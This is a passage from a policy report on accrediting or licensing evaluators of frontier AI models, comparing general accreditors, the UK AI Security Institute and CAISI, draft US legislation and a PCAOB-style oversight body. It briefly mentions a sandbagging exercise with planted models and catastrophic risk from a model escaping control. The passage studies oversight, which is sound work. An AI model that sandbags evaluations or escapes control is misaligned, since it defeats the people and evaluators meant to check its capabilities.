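Accreditation bodies compete in the United States. IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025* says that laboratories generally begin the process by choosing one. IAS's competitors include A2LA and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), and the federal government runs its own laboratory programme, NVLAP. Public authorities decide programme by programme whose accreditation to accept. For environmental laboratories, according to ANAB, Florida recognises only two accreditors, Louisiana gave ANAB a three-year contract to carry out assessments, and California accepts ANAB's assessments in place of the state's own. Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency might similarly keep the power to designate AI evaluators while relying on an accreditor to examine their competence.

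When accreditation bodies compete, an evaluator can choose a lenient one. A British evaluator can't, because UKAS is its only option, but it must wait if UKAS is slow to open a programme.

Other countries have chosen different legal forms. Korea's laboratory accreditor, KOLAS, is part of a government standards agency. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) is part of a council that includes representatives of government, industry, certifiers and non-governmental organisations.

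### The rules for accreditors

Under ISO/IEC 17011, which all of these bodies are supposed to follow, an accreditor may not sell the services it accredits or advise applicants on how to pass. The people who assess an application may not also decide on it. The accreditor must also use competent assessors, manage threats to its impartiality, hear complaints and appeals, publish what it has accredited, and reassess each organisation it accredits at least every five years.

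European co-operation for Accreditation, a regional association, organises the peer evaluations of UKAS. The business department receives a summary and may ask the evaluators to examine matters outside their normal scope. Ministers could use that power to have a new AI programme examined early. The evaluators could establish whether UKAS had followed its procedures, but they would probably struggle to judge whether its AI assessors knew their subject, because their own organisations also have little experience of frontier AI.

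### An application from start to finish

If an evaluator asked UKAS to accredit its hacking test, UKAS would probably begin with a development pilot, because it has no programme for this. Applicants to a pilot pay the ordinary application fee under UKAS's *Standard Terms of Business*.

The evaluator would start by proposing a scope. A2LA's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026), issued to a Spanish laboratory that tests car electronics among other things, lists each test with the number of its published method, such as ISO 11452-4 for one kind of electrical interference. A test of an AI model's hacking ability has no such number, so the scope would have to name the evaluator's own procedure and its version, which raises the problem of validating in-house methods. Readers would need to look up the scope because the certificate alone contains very little information. ANAB's *Certificate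 of Accreditation* (2026) for a Texas laboratory is valid only when the current scope document accompanies it.

Next, assessors review the evaluator's documents. India's accreditor, NABCB, publishes the form it uses to review the documents of firms that certify AI management systems. The form, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, reproduces the requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 clause by clause. The applicant notes next to each clause where its documents address it, and the assessors answer yes or no and add comments. The form has room for two rounds of replies.

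Some of these requirements would suit evaluators of frontier models. Certifiers may not advise their clients on AI management or outsource their audits. Before an audit, they must ask the client whether it will withhold any confidential material, such as source code. If they cannot audit adequately without that material, they must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead until it arranges access. An equivalent rule for evaluators would stop an accredited laboratory from issuing a confident report on a model it had barely been able to examine.

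The competence rules for auditors would need replacing, because someone could meet them without ever having tried to get a language model to do anything difficult. The rules require at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, with at least one year related to AI systems, as well as at least 24 hours of training and some supervised audits.

After reviewing the documents, the accreditation body sends assessors to visit. UKAS's *Accreditation costs* gives the example of a small soil-testing laboratory, where a lead assessor and two technical assessors each spend a day and a half on site. At an AI evaluator, the technical assessors would inspect the practice computers, read records of past runs and ask staff how they got the best performance out of a model.

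Assessors also watch applicants work. UKAS did so in Britain, the United States, China and India for its AI management-system programme. A hacking test is harder to observe, because the agent may run for days while the evaluator's staff do little, and the developer may not let outsiders see an unreleased model. The evaluator could demonstrate the test on a public model instead. Assessors would then see whether the evaluator could run the test, but not how it coped with a developer's deadlines and restrictions.

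The assessors report their findings, and the applicant sends evidence that it has corrected the faults. If UKAS then grants accreditation, it lasts four years. UKAS makes its first surveillance visit after six months and the others roughly a year apart, checking a sample of the accredited activities each time. It carries out a full reassessment in the fourth year. An evaluator that wants to add a test in the meantime applies for an extension to its scope and pays separately. A UKAS laboratory certificate is "subject to continuing conformity" with UKAS's requirements, so a laboratory that stops meeting them can lose a single test from its scope or its whole accreditation.

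### What it would cost

These are UKAS's estimates for the soil laboratory at 2026–27 prices, before tax.

| Stage | Assessors' time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Application | – | £1,796 |
| Pre-assessment (optional) | 3.5 days | £4,695 |
| Initial assessment | 7.25 days | £9,815 |
| Each surveillance assessment (three in all) | 5.25 days | £6,758 |
| Reassessment in year four | 7.25 days | £9,465 |

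The total is about £41,000 over the first cycle, or £46,000 with the pre-assessment. UKAS says a laboratory with a larger scope would pay £8,837.50 a year for surveillance and £15,740 for reassessment. Even these sums are much smaller than the cost Brundage and colleagues expect for a single frontier audit.

An AI evaluator should expect to pay more than the soil laboratory. UKAS assumes in its estimate that it will not need niche outside experts who charge over £650 a day, and specialists in frontier AI may well charge more than that. The estimate also leaves out planted-problem tests, which would probably cost far more than the assessors' visits.

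### The record in AI so far

Most of the general accreditors' AI work concerns management systems. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for these systems, came out in December 2023, and ANAB opened a programme for certifiers the following month. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* reported 15 certifiers in the programme when the first few were still finishing the process. By early October 2024, Corporate Compliance Insights had reported that Schellman was the first to gain ANAB accreditation for the standard.

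UKAS took longer. In July 2024, BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* reported six applications to join UKAS's pilot, though UKAS's *Pilot accreditation update* now gives the number as eight. At the time, UKAS was still writing the competence criteria for its assessors. It later formed a technical advisory committee and hired specialists under contract. By September 2025, seven certifiers were close to finishing and twelve more were working through their applications.

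BSI (2025), a British certifier, announced on 17 November 2025 that it had received the first UKAS accreditation. Other bodies had already accredited certifiers, including Schellman in America and DNV, which had accreditation from the Dutch body RvA by February 2025. UKAS has since closed its pilot and now handles applications as ordinary business, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. ANAB accredited the German certifier DQS (2026) in February 2026 and BSI (2026) in March. BSI now holds British, Dutch and American accreditations for the same work.

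The British, American and Indian programmes use the same two standards for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* adds an accreditation rule. The Indian programme differs more in how it handles scope. Under NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria for Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026), revised in April, the accreditor sets no sectors, and each certifier defines its own technical areas according to the risk and complexity of the AI and the client's business. CRN Asia's *Mphasis achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certification for responsible AI governance* reports that an Indian technology company received a certificate under this programme.

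Letting certifiers draw these boundaries is reasonable for management systems, which differ greatly between a hospital and a bank, but letting frontier evaluators do so would be risky. An evaluator could define "language models" as a single area and so claim competence in both biology and hacking.

Accreditors have also begun to cover the certification of individuals. On 18 August 2026, UKAS extended the accreditation of PECB, a training and certification company, to two certificates, ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Implementer and Lead Auditor. ANAB had already accredited similar certificates from TRECCERT. PECB (2026) describes the holders as people "implementing and auditing AI systems", which overstates what the certificates cover, because both concern management systems.

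None of these programmes covers measuring dangerous capabilities. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

### Accredited AI laboratories and inspectors

At least one laboratory holds ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for testing AI models. In November 2024, the Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute at Dong-Eui University in Korea added the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 4213 to the scope of its KOLAS accreditation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector*. The specification concerns how well a machine-learning model classifies items. The rest of the laboratory's 22 accredited standards deal with software products, data quality and functional safety.

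The Korean case shows that a general accreditor can fit AI testing into its existing procedures when a published method exists. But classification is easy to test, because the laboratory counts how many items with known labels the model gets right. A hacking evaluator has to work out whether a failure came from the model or from poor elicitation. In July 2025, an industry forum also designated the laboratory to test AI system quality, Asia Business Daily reported, but this was not a KOLAS accreditation.

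In a newer American example, ANAB (2026) announced in June 2026 that it had accredited Nvidia's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab to ISO/IEC 17020. The laboratory inspects the safety of physical AI, such as robots and autonomous machines, for companies that build with Nvidia's Halos technology. Nvidia therefore owns the inspector of systems built on its own products. The standard allows this, as it has long had a category for inspection bodies tied to suppliers. A scheme for frontier AI that used the standard without further conditions might let a developer seek accreditation for its own inspectors.

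Specialist organisations have come closer to accrediting the testers of language models. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes a programme that Singapore's AI Verify Foundation announced in May for firms that look for weaknesses in companies' AI products. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity body CREST opened an accreditation in August for firms that test the security of generative AI systems. Both programmes are for businesses buying or deploying AI, and finding a flaw in a company's chatbot is a different job from measuring whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe.

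### How the British government weighed accreditation

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) compared three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: building a profession by certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes that assurance firms use (such as bias audits), and accrediting the firms themselves. Ministers chose to start with the profession and planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assurance firms need from their clients.

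In its AI assurance roadmap, the UK government said accreditation could give assurance firms a mark of credibility, make them easier for customers to find and help them sell abroad. But it judged the market "not yet mature enough" for accreditation or process certification to deliver its full benefits. Firms offered such varied services that general requirements would be hard to write, and there were few standards to accredit against. The government thought accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible way to raise quality among these firms in the near term. UKAS presented its pilot as aligned with the roadmap, which is partly fair, although the government had prioritised professional certification over accreditation.

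The roadmap covers the whole assurance market, and its argument about variety is much weaker for frontier evaluation alone. An ISO/IEC 17025 scope can be as narrow as one test, so nobody has to write requirements that suit every assurance firm. The shortage of standards is a more serious obstacle for frontier AI than for the market as a whole, because most dangerous-capability tests lack even the new published standards that exist for bias audits and performance tests.

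Since August 2026, a UKAS-accredited organisation, PECB, has issued certificates of competence in AI assurance, so the roadmap's criticism that none did is out of date. This helps a little with building the profession the government wants, but it does not increase the number of people who can test a frontier model.

### Hiring the missing expertise

A general accreditor could begin with procedures that other industries have used for decades. It already knows how to investigate ownership and contracts, follow up on faults, hear appeals and withdraw approvals. Because it does no testing itself, it would have no methods to defend and would not be judging competitors. It also collects fees from many industries, so a few unhappy AI evaluators, or the developers behind them, could do little harm to its finances.

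The main objection to using a general accreditation body is that hardly any of its assessors understand frontier AI evaluation. A lead assessor who is excellent at assessing soil laboratories could confirm that an AI evaluator's records were complete without noticing that its staff had underestimated a model's capabilities because they gave it poor tools.

Supporters of this route can reply that accreditors often hire outside experts. UKAS did so for its AI pilot and publicly invited more technical experts to come forward. The extra cost should also be manageable. In the soil laboratory's initial assessment, the two technical assessors spend a total of three days on site. If AI specialists cost an extra £2,000 a day, the bill would rise by £6,000, which an evaluator doing frontier work could afford.

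Finding suitable people without conflicts of interest would be harder. An expert from a rival evaluator, for example, would learn a lot about the applicant's methods in three days. UKAS would also need a staff member who could choose the experts and resolve their disagreements. In soil testing, a published method usually settles these, but two good specialists might differ over whether the tasks in a hacking test are any guide to real attacks. A generalist would have no sound way to choose between them.

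A small permanent team of AI specialists would deal with part of this. Under the memorandum, UKAS can ask the government to help pay for new services that support government policy, so the team would not have to wait for fees from the first few evaluators. In the management-system pilot, UKAS accepted applications while still deciding what its assessors needed to know. For frontier AI, it should decide this first, and it would be safer to test the assessors on an evaluation with known flaws before they assess real ones.

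## Having a government AI institute vet evaluators

Government AI institutes already employ the specialists that a general accreditation body would have to hire. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's CAISI run the kinds of tests an accreditor would have to judge, sometimes on unreleased models. Neither appears to have accredited an evaluator, so the case for them rests on their staff's expertise.

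### AISI and CAISI today

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests the most powerful models before release, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It also tests models that are already public, and recently found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

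CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute. It was recently renamed for the second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the bills in Congress use the older name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, receives, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, CAISI's budget would cover about 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

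Five developers have testing agreements with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Their agreements cover evaluations before release and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the tests will take place in classified environments.

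### What testers can see that other assessors can't

Suppose an evaluator applying for approval to run the hacking test reports that a model solved 30 per cent of the tasks. An AISI assessor could spend a week improving the prompts and tools for the same model and see whether the score rises to 50 per cent. If it does, the applicant is bad at elicitation, which an inspection of its documents would not have shown as clearly.

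Early access to models also helps the institute's staff see when an applicant's test is already too easy, because they may know that an unreleased model solves every task months before anyone who works only with public models. They could also establish the agreed score for the reference model suggested earlier, since AISI does much the same work when it compares open and closed models.

Security clearance matters most for biology and weapons. An evaluator's harmless stand-in for a dangerous task is useful only if it resembles the real task, the details of which may be secret. Cleared institute staff can check the resemblance, while an outside assessor would probably have to take the evaluator's word for it. But an institute might refuse an applicant for reasons it cannot disclose, leaving the applicant no good way to contest the decision.

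AISI and its partners also built the models for the sandbagging exercise described earlier. An accreditor that wanted to test applicants on planted problems would need people who can build such models.

None of this makes an institute good at checking ownership and contracts or at handling complaints, which general accreditors do every day. Its experience is also mainly in testing models, but the most detailed American proposal would have it license auditors who examine companies.

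### The licence in the Great American AI Act

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Section 112 would require large frontier developers to hire IVOs licensed by CAISI's director. The sponsors wanted private organisations to do the auditing because they consider such organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator", according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office.

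Any person or organisation could apply by submitting a plan. The plan would have to explain how the applicant will judge whether a developer's safety precautions are adequate, check that the developer is complying with the law, prescribe corrections and verify that the developer makes them, and keep its own methods up to date. The director could ask for more information.

Before granting a licence, the director would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO audits reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, by helping someone build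 a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The finding about the plan is badly worded for a licence. An auditor can check whether a developer's precautions are adequate, but only the developer can make them adequate, so no audit plan can ensure that they are. There is also no accepted way to weigh a model's benefits against a small chance of catastrophe. A director who applied the wording strictly might therefore license nobody, and any looser reading would mean signing findings without evidence. It would be better to require a plan that can reliably detect inadequate precautions, because that finding would at least be about the evaluator.

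The plan must also be adequate for every category of catastrophic risk. A biology specialist could not get this licence without also covering cyberattacks and loss of control, whereas an accreditor working to ISO/IEC 17025 could approve a laboratory for biology tests alone. The licence therefore favours large firms that can assemble all the skills, and there may be few of them.

The list of required findings doesn't include staff competence, although the director must set qualifications for IVOs under section 102 of the draft. Neither section requires applicants to pass a practical test. The director could add one by regulation and should do so, because the decision would otherwise rest largely on a written plan.

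### How long it lasts and how an IVO loses it

The draft does not say how long a licence lasts. It provides only for "periodically relicensing" IVOs and charging renewal fees, so the director's regulations would have to set the period. The licensing provisions would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renews them.

The Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to establish the centre in law and three more months to appoint a director. Developers would have to hire a licensed IVO within a year of enactment. If the Secretary used all the time allowed, the director would have about seven months to write the regulations, consult the public on them, assess applicants and issue licences. An IVO licensed at the end of that year could count on only two years of work under the law, a short time to recover the cost of building a specialist team.

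The director would have to revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified do not achieve acceptable risk mitigation, or did not in the past.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
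- It has not met its obligations under the section.
- Anything else shows that it cannot verify acceptable risk mitigation.

Expert panels on particular risks could advise the director on granting and revoking licences. Section 102 would also allow suspension and other discipline. Revoking licences for obsolescence is sensible in principle, but mandatory revocation is too severe a response to one outdated method. A general accreditor could remove a single test from an evaluator's scope, whereas the director would have to revoke the whole licence, even if the evaluator's other methods were the best available.

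The licence matters more because it comes with legal protection. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had audited, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Fear of being sued usually gives auditors some reason to be careful. Immunity would remove most of that fear, so CAISI's supervision would have to do more to keep auditors careful.

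### What CAISI would learn from the audits

Much of that supervision would depend on reports.

| Report to CAISI | Who sends it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and assessment | IVO | After each audit, normally every six months |
| Post-audit report, with the IVO's opinion on the planned corrections | Developer | Within 30 days of the audit |
| Supplemental report | IVO | Within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding no longer holds |
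| Response to a supplemental report, with the IVO's opinion | Developer | Within a further seven days |

Each audit report would have to describe the IVO's methods, the material it reviewed and any limits on its access. A senior official of the IVO would certify that the IVO was qualified and had no conflicts of interest. CAISI could also demand the unredacted report and the supporting files. This would be unusually close supervision, since a general accreditor usually sees a sample of an evaluator's work about once a year.

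CAISI could also order an extra audit to reproduce an earlier finding. If a different IVO carried it out, the director would have two independent results for the same company. This would be less rigorous than a proficiency test, because nobody would know the right answer, but the director could investigate any large disagreement between the results.

The public would see much less. The reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and CAISI would publish only summaries of findings across audits. The two sections don't require CAISI to publish a list of licensed IVOs or its reasons for licensing them, whereas accreditors routinely publish at least a list of the organizations they accredit.

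The sponsors' later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would move licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Only the very largest developers would have to hire an IVO, starting no earlier than a year after the first suitable licence is issued. An IVO could keep its licence after a model falls short if the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make.

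Neither proposal is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the later one as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Europe appoints experts for particular jobs

The European Union gives its AI Office, part of the European Commission, a narrower power. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance with the law when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint experts to do this on its behalf. They must be independent of AI providers, have relevant technical expertise, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

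Appointment avoids some of the difficulties in section 112. The Commission only has to decide whether an expert can do the job at hand, and as the client it sees how well the expert did it. It can also demand access to the model and fine a developer that refuses. But an appointment is of little use to others, such as foreign regulators, who learn only that the Commission once trusted this expert with one task.

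A different text, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, covers the evaluators that developers hire. Developers sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. In most cases, signatories must appoint qualified outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. Evaluators qualify if they have significant expertise in the risk, are technically skilled and experienced in testing models, have suitable information security, and agree to protect commercial secrets.

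Each developer applies these conditions itself. It may also go without outside evaluators if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The AI Office can question that claim afterwards, but it does not approve evaluators in advance. If the AI Office published a list of evaluators it considered qualified, the exemption would be much harder to misuse. The list could naturally start with the experts the office appoints under Article 92.

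### Lessons from nine other auditing regimes

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein and colleagues (2024) examined nine auditing regimes, mostly for high-risk industries, to work out who should audit advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, especially grey-box and white-box ones, in which the tester sees some or all of a model's internal workings. Their reasons are the risks of advanced AI, the sensitivity of the information auditors need, and the high cost of verifying developers' claims. Private evaluators would do other work under public oversight.

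They also argue that a public body's capacity should grow with the industry's risk, size and concentration. In a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU, that could mean employing hundreds of people for auditing, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. On the assumptions above, 300 people would cost $75 million a year, more than seven times CAISI's whole budget.

The study supports having a public institute with deep access to models, but it concerns who should carry out audits and is not an argument for letting the same body license everyone else. Such an institute would know a great deal about evaluators. However, the more testing it does, the more often private evaluators will work on the same models and sometimes reach different conclusions.

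### When the tester licenses other testers

The Great American AI Act would put one director in charge of both CAISI's own evaluations of AI systems and the licensing of IVOs. The draft does not require separate staff for the two jobs.

An institute competes with evaluators for staff and developers' attention, and may also work with them. AISI awards research grants and runs studies with outside partners, and its staff might find it awkward to reject an organisation they had paid or published with. Other applicants would reasonably wonder whether they were getting the same treatment.

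Supporters can reply that a government institute sells nothing, so it doesn't gain customers by keeping rivals out. It also has few staff, so it would probably welcome more good evaluators. This is a fair answer to the worry about competition, but not to the one about scientific disagreement.

If a licensed IVO concludes that a developer's safeguards against misuse are adequate and CAISI's own testers then break them, CAISI's director could find that a model verified by the IVO had failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, which would require revoking the IVO's license. The IVO may have been careless, or CAISI's testers may have used an unrealistic attack, but the director deciding between the two would be the testers' boss. IVOs would soon learn that it was safer to agree with CAISI, and much of the value of a second opinion would be lost.

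Separating licensing from testing would help. NIST is familiar with this kind of arrangement, since it already houses NVLAP alongside its own laboratories. An official with no part in model testing could make the licensing decisions, with CAISI's testers as technical advisers. If a proposed revocation rested on CAISI's own results, a different IVO could first repeat the work under the power to order extra audits. The FRONTIER Act's separate under secretary would be a step in this direction, although both offices would still belong to the Commerce Department. The testers would keep some influence as advisers, which is hard to avoid because they are the people who understand the tests. Sharing the decision with an accreditation body would reduce that influence further.

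### Access that depends on goodwill

Much of an institute's expertise comes from working with unreleased models, which developers in Britain and America share voluntarily. If an institute rejected a developer's preferred evaluator, the developer might be slower to share its next model. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Licensing evaluators would make AISI's position more delicate.

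Compulsory audits would make CAISI less dependent on developers' cooperation. Section 112 would require developers to open their records and systems to the IVOs, and CAISI could read the results even if a developer had stopped cooperating with CAISI's own tests. But CAISI's staff would not get the practical experience of testing the model, and their knowledge would slowly go out of date.

The draft also tries to reassure companies, but in a way that could interfere with licensing. When an organisation gives CAISI information in the course of the centre's duties, section 102 would bar any government body from using it to regulate that organisation's related activity. The protection covers evaluators of advanced AI as well as developers, and the centre's duties include licensing. Read literally, the clause could stop CAISI from using an applicant's own information to decide on its licence.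 Congress presumably doesn't intend this, and a short exception would fix it.

### Changes of government and of mission

CAISI's recent history is the best evidence for the objection that an institute's mission changes with its government. It was the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it and turned it towards national security and competition. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of being hired. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director soon, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*, but in November the post was still vacant.

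Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Two former officials told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the centre might soften its findings to suit the technology industry, while others think a closer link to the president could bring it more money.

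This kind of instability would harm a licensing scheme even if nobody interfered with its decisions. Evaluators need several years to build teams, which is hard to plan when the institute's director might leave within months and its priorities might change with the next election.

Establishing the institute in law would help. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a separate bill to do that for CAISI, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But a law protects an institute from ministers only if it is written to do so. The Great American AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary choose the director, who would have no fixed term. AISI is a directorate of a government department, so it is no more independent of its minister than CAISI would be of the Commerce Secretary under that act.

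Deciding which risks deserve a licence depends on who is in power, but checking whether an evaluator's practice computers work or whether it finds planted problems does not. If the institute set clear technical criteria and published each decision with reasons, a new government would find it harder to change the outcome quietly.

### How many people licensing would take

Vetting evaluators takes far fewer people than testing models, so the staffing objection is weaker than it looks. If six developers each produced two audit reports a year, and two people spent a month on each report, the work would take 24 person-months, or two full-time staff. If five evaluators also applied each year, and assessing each one took four people three months, that would require five more full-time staff, for a total of seven.

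Even so, seven people would be about a sixth of a 40-person centre, and they would be drawn from the specialists who test new models. If a developer were about to release an alarming model, licensing work would probably wait. A new set of models with planted problems would add a lot of work, and so would an appeal.

The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, and would let it recover costs through fees. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The centre could also pay technical experts up to the level of the Vice President's salary, which is high for government but well below what a frontier developer can offer. If CAISI had to take on licensing with its present budget, it would be wiser to start with one type of test and a handful of evaluators than to license auditors for every catastrophic risk at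 once.

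## Creating a dedicated oversight body

A legislature that doubts both general accreditors and government testers can create a new body to approve and supervise AI evaluators. This body could employ specialists permanently and would have no tests of its own to defend, but it would start without staff, procedures or a reputation. No such body appears to exist for frontier AI, though California considered creating one in 2026.

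### Three proposals

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The government would give final approval to its standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They hope a non-profit could change its methods as quickly as the private sector does.

The paper separately recommends that "the AI evaluation ecosystem" establish an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. If the programme came first, evaluators could end up writing their own entry requirements. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would need accreditation, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. This makes the government's approval of the standards more important, though it is no reason to dismiss the proposal.

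The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors against minimum benchmarks and supervise them directly. The body would also assign auditors to developers and collect fees from companies that opted in. The paper argues, in part, that recent Supreme Court decisions have made independent federal agencies weaker technical overseers, so Congress should have these agencies supervise private auditors instead.

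Kalkar and colleagues describe the most detailed design, an "IVO designation & oversight body" that must not carry out evaluations itself. The body could be part of an agency or stand alone. They say it may be wise to protect it from political shifts and government salary caps. As evidence that an accreditor doesn't have to be part of government, they cite ABET, the non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees.

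This body would read every evaluation report in full, including the confidential parts. It would check some evaluations chosen at random, along with high-stakes ones and those that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept each evaluation as it stood, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the analysis or do more testing at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments.

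| Proposal | Legal form | Main powers | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Non-profit | Hold auditors to standards; revoke accreditation | Approves the standards |
| Federation of American Scientists | Federal clearinghouse | Accredit, supervise and assign auditors | Oversees auditing firms directly |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Agency or standalone body | Designate evaluators by type of work; review their evaluations; withdraw designation | Depends on the legal form |

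The best of these arrangements seems to be for the government to approve standards and the body to decide individual cases. Ministers would remain responsible for how strict the scheme was, but they would have no routine way to protect a favoured evaluator or punish one that caused them trouble.

In the design by Kalkar and colleagues, the oversight body would decide before an evaluation starts whether the evaluator's requests for information were proportionate. This creates a problem: if the evaluator missed something because the body had cut back its requests, the body would be reviewing the results of its own decision. Their scheme already has a separate authority to settle disputes between evaluators and companies over access, so it would be simpler to let that authority judge proportionality too.

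Kalkar and colleagues' scheme also needs a separately governed fund administrator, accredited certifiers of individual evaluators, institutions that validate methods, and panels to review contested findings. They acknowledge that many of these do not exist yet. That is a lot of institutions for a handful of frontier developers, although they also want the system to cover ordinary business uses of AI, which would give it much more to do.

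### How the PCAOB works

Congress created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, both audited by Arthur Andersen. Until then, American auditors had largely supervised themselves, with one firm reviewing another's work.

An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit companies that sell securities to the American public. The board inspects a firm every year if it has more than 100 such clients, and at least once every three years otherwise. Inspectors choose audits to review, read the working papers, question the staff and decide whether the evidence supported the firm's signed opinion.

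The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within twelve months. It can also fine firms, bar individuals from the work and revoke a firm's registration.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, appoints the board's five members, approves its rules and budget, and hears appeals against its penalties. As Kalkar and colleagues explain, compulsory fees on listed companies and broker-dealers fund the board, and a company that doesn't pay can face legal action. An accounting firm therefore can't cut the board's funding by taking its business elsewhere.

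A dedicated oversight body could inspect evaluators' finished work. Its inspectors might choose an evaluator's report on a developer's safeguards, read the test transcripts behind it and ask why the evaluator stopped testing when it did. They could also rerun some of the tests, but the law creating the body would need to require developers to keep the tested version of the model and let inspectors use it.

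### Did inspections improve audits?

The evidence suggests that inspections helped, though researchers cannot observe audit quality directly. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) examines more than 600 accounting firms, each with fewer than 100 SEC-registered clients, that left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These firms were of lower quality than those that stayed, and their former clients became more likely to receive a warning that the business might fail. DeFond and Lennox conclude that inspections encouraged weaker auditors to leave, but the Act changed many other things at the same time.

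*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) isolates the effect better, because it uses the fact that the new regime reached companies at different times, depending on their auditors and when their financial years ended. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under public oversight, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. The result is encouraging, but it measures what investors believed, and they could in principle have put too much faith in the inspections.

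The board's own inspections are less encouraging. Its staff found at least one serious deficiency in 40 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2022, 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Such a deficiency means the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still have been right. Inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky, so the rates for all audits are probably lower. Even so, these rates came two decades after inspections began, in a profession with settled standards and a long tradition of training. An AI oversight body should expect to find plenty of poor work in its early years, and the law establishing it should let it order corrections without revoking an accreditation each time.

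Between 2015 and 2017, current and former PCAOB employees helped people at the accounting firm KPMG obtain confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019. An AI body that planted flawed models among evaluators' ordinary work would also be vulnerable to leaks, because its staff would know which models were the tests and could later take jobs with the evaluators.

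### From statute to first inspections

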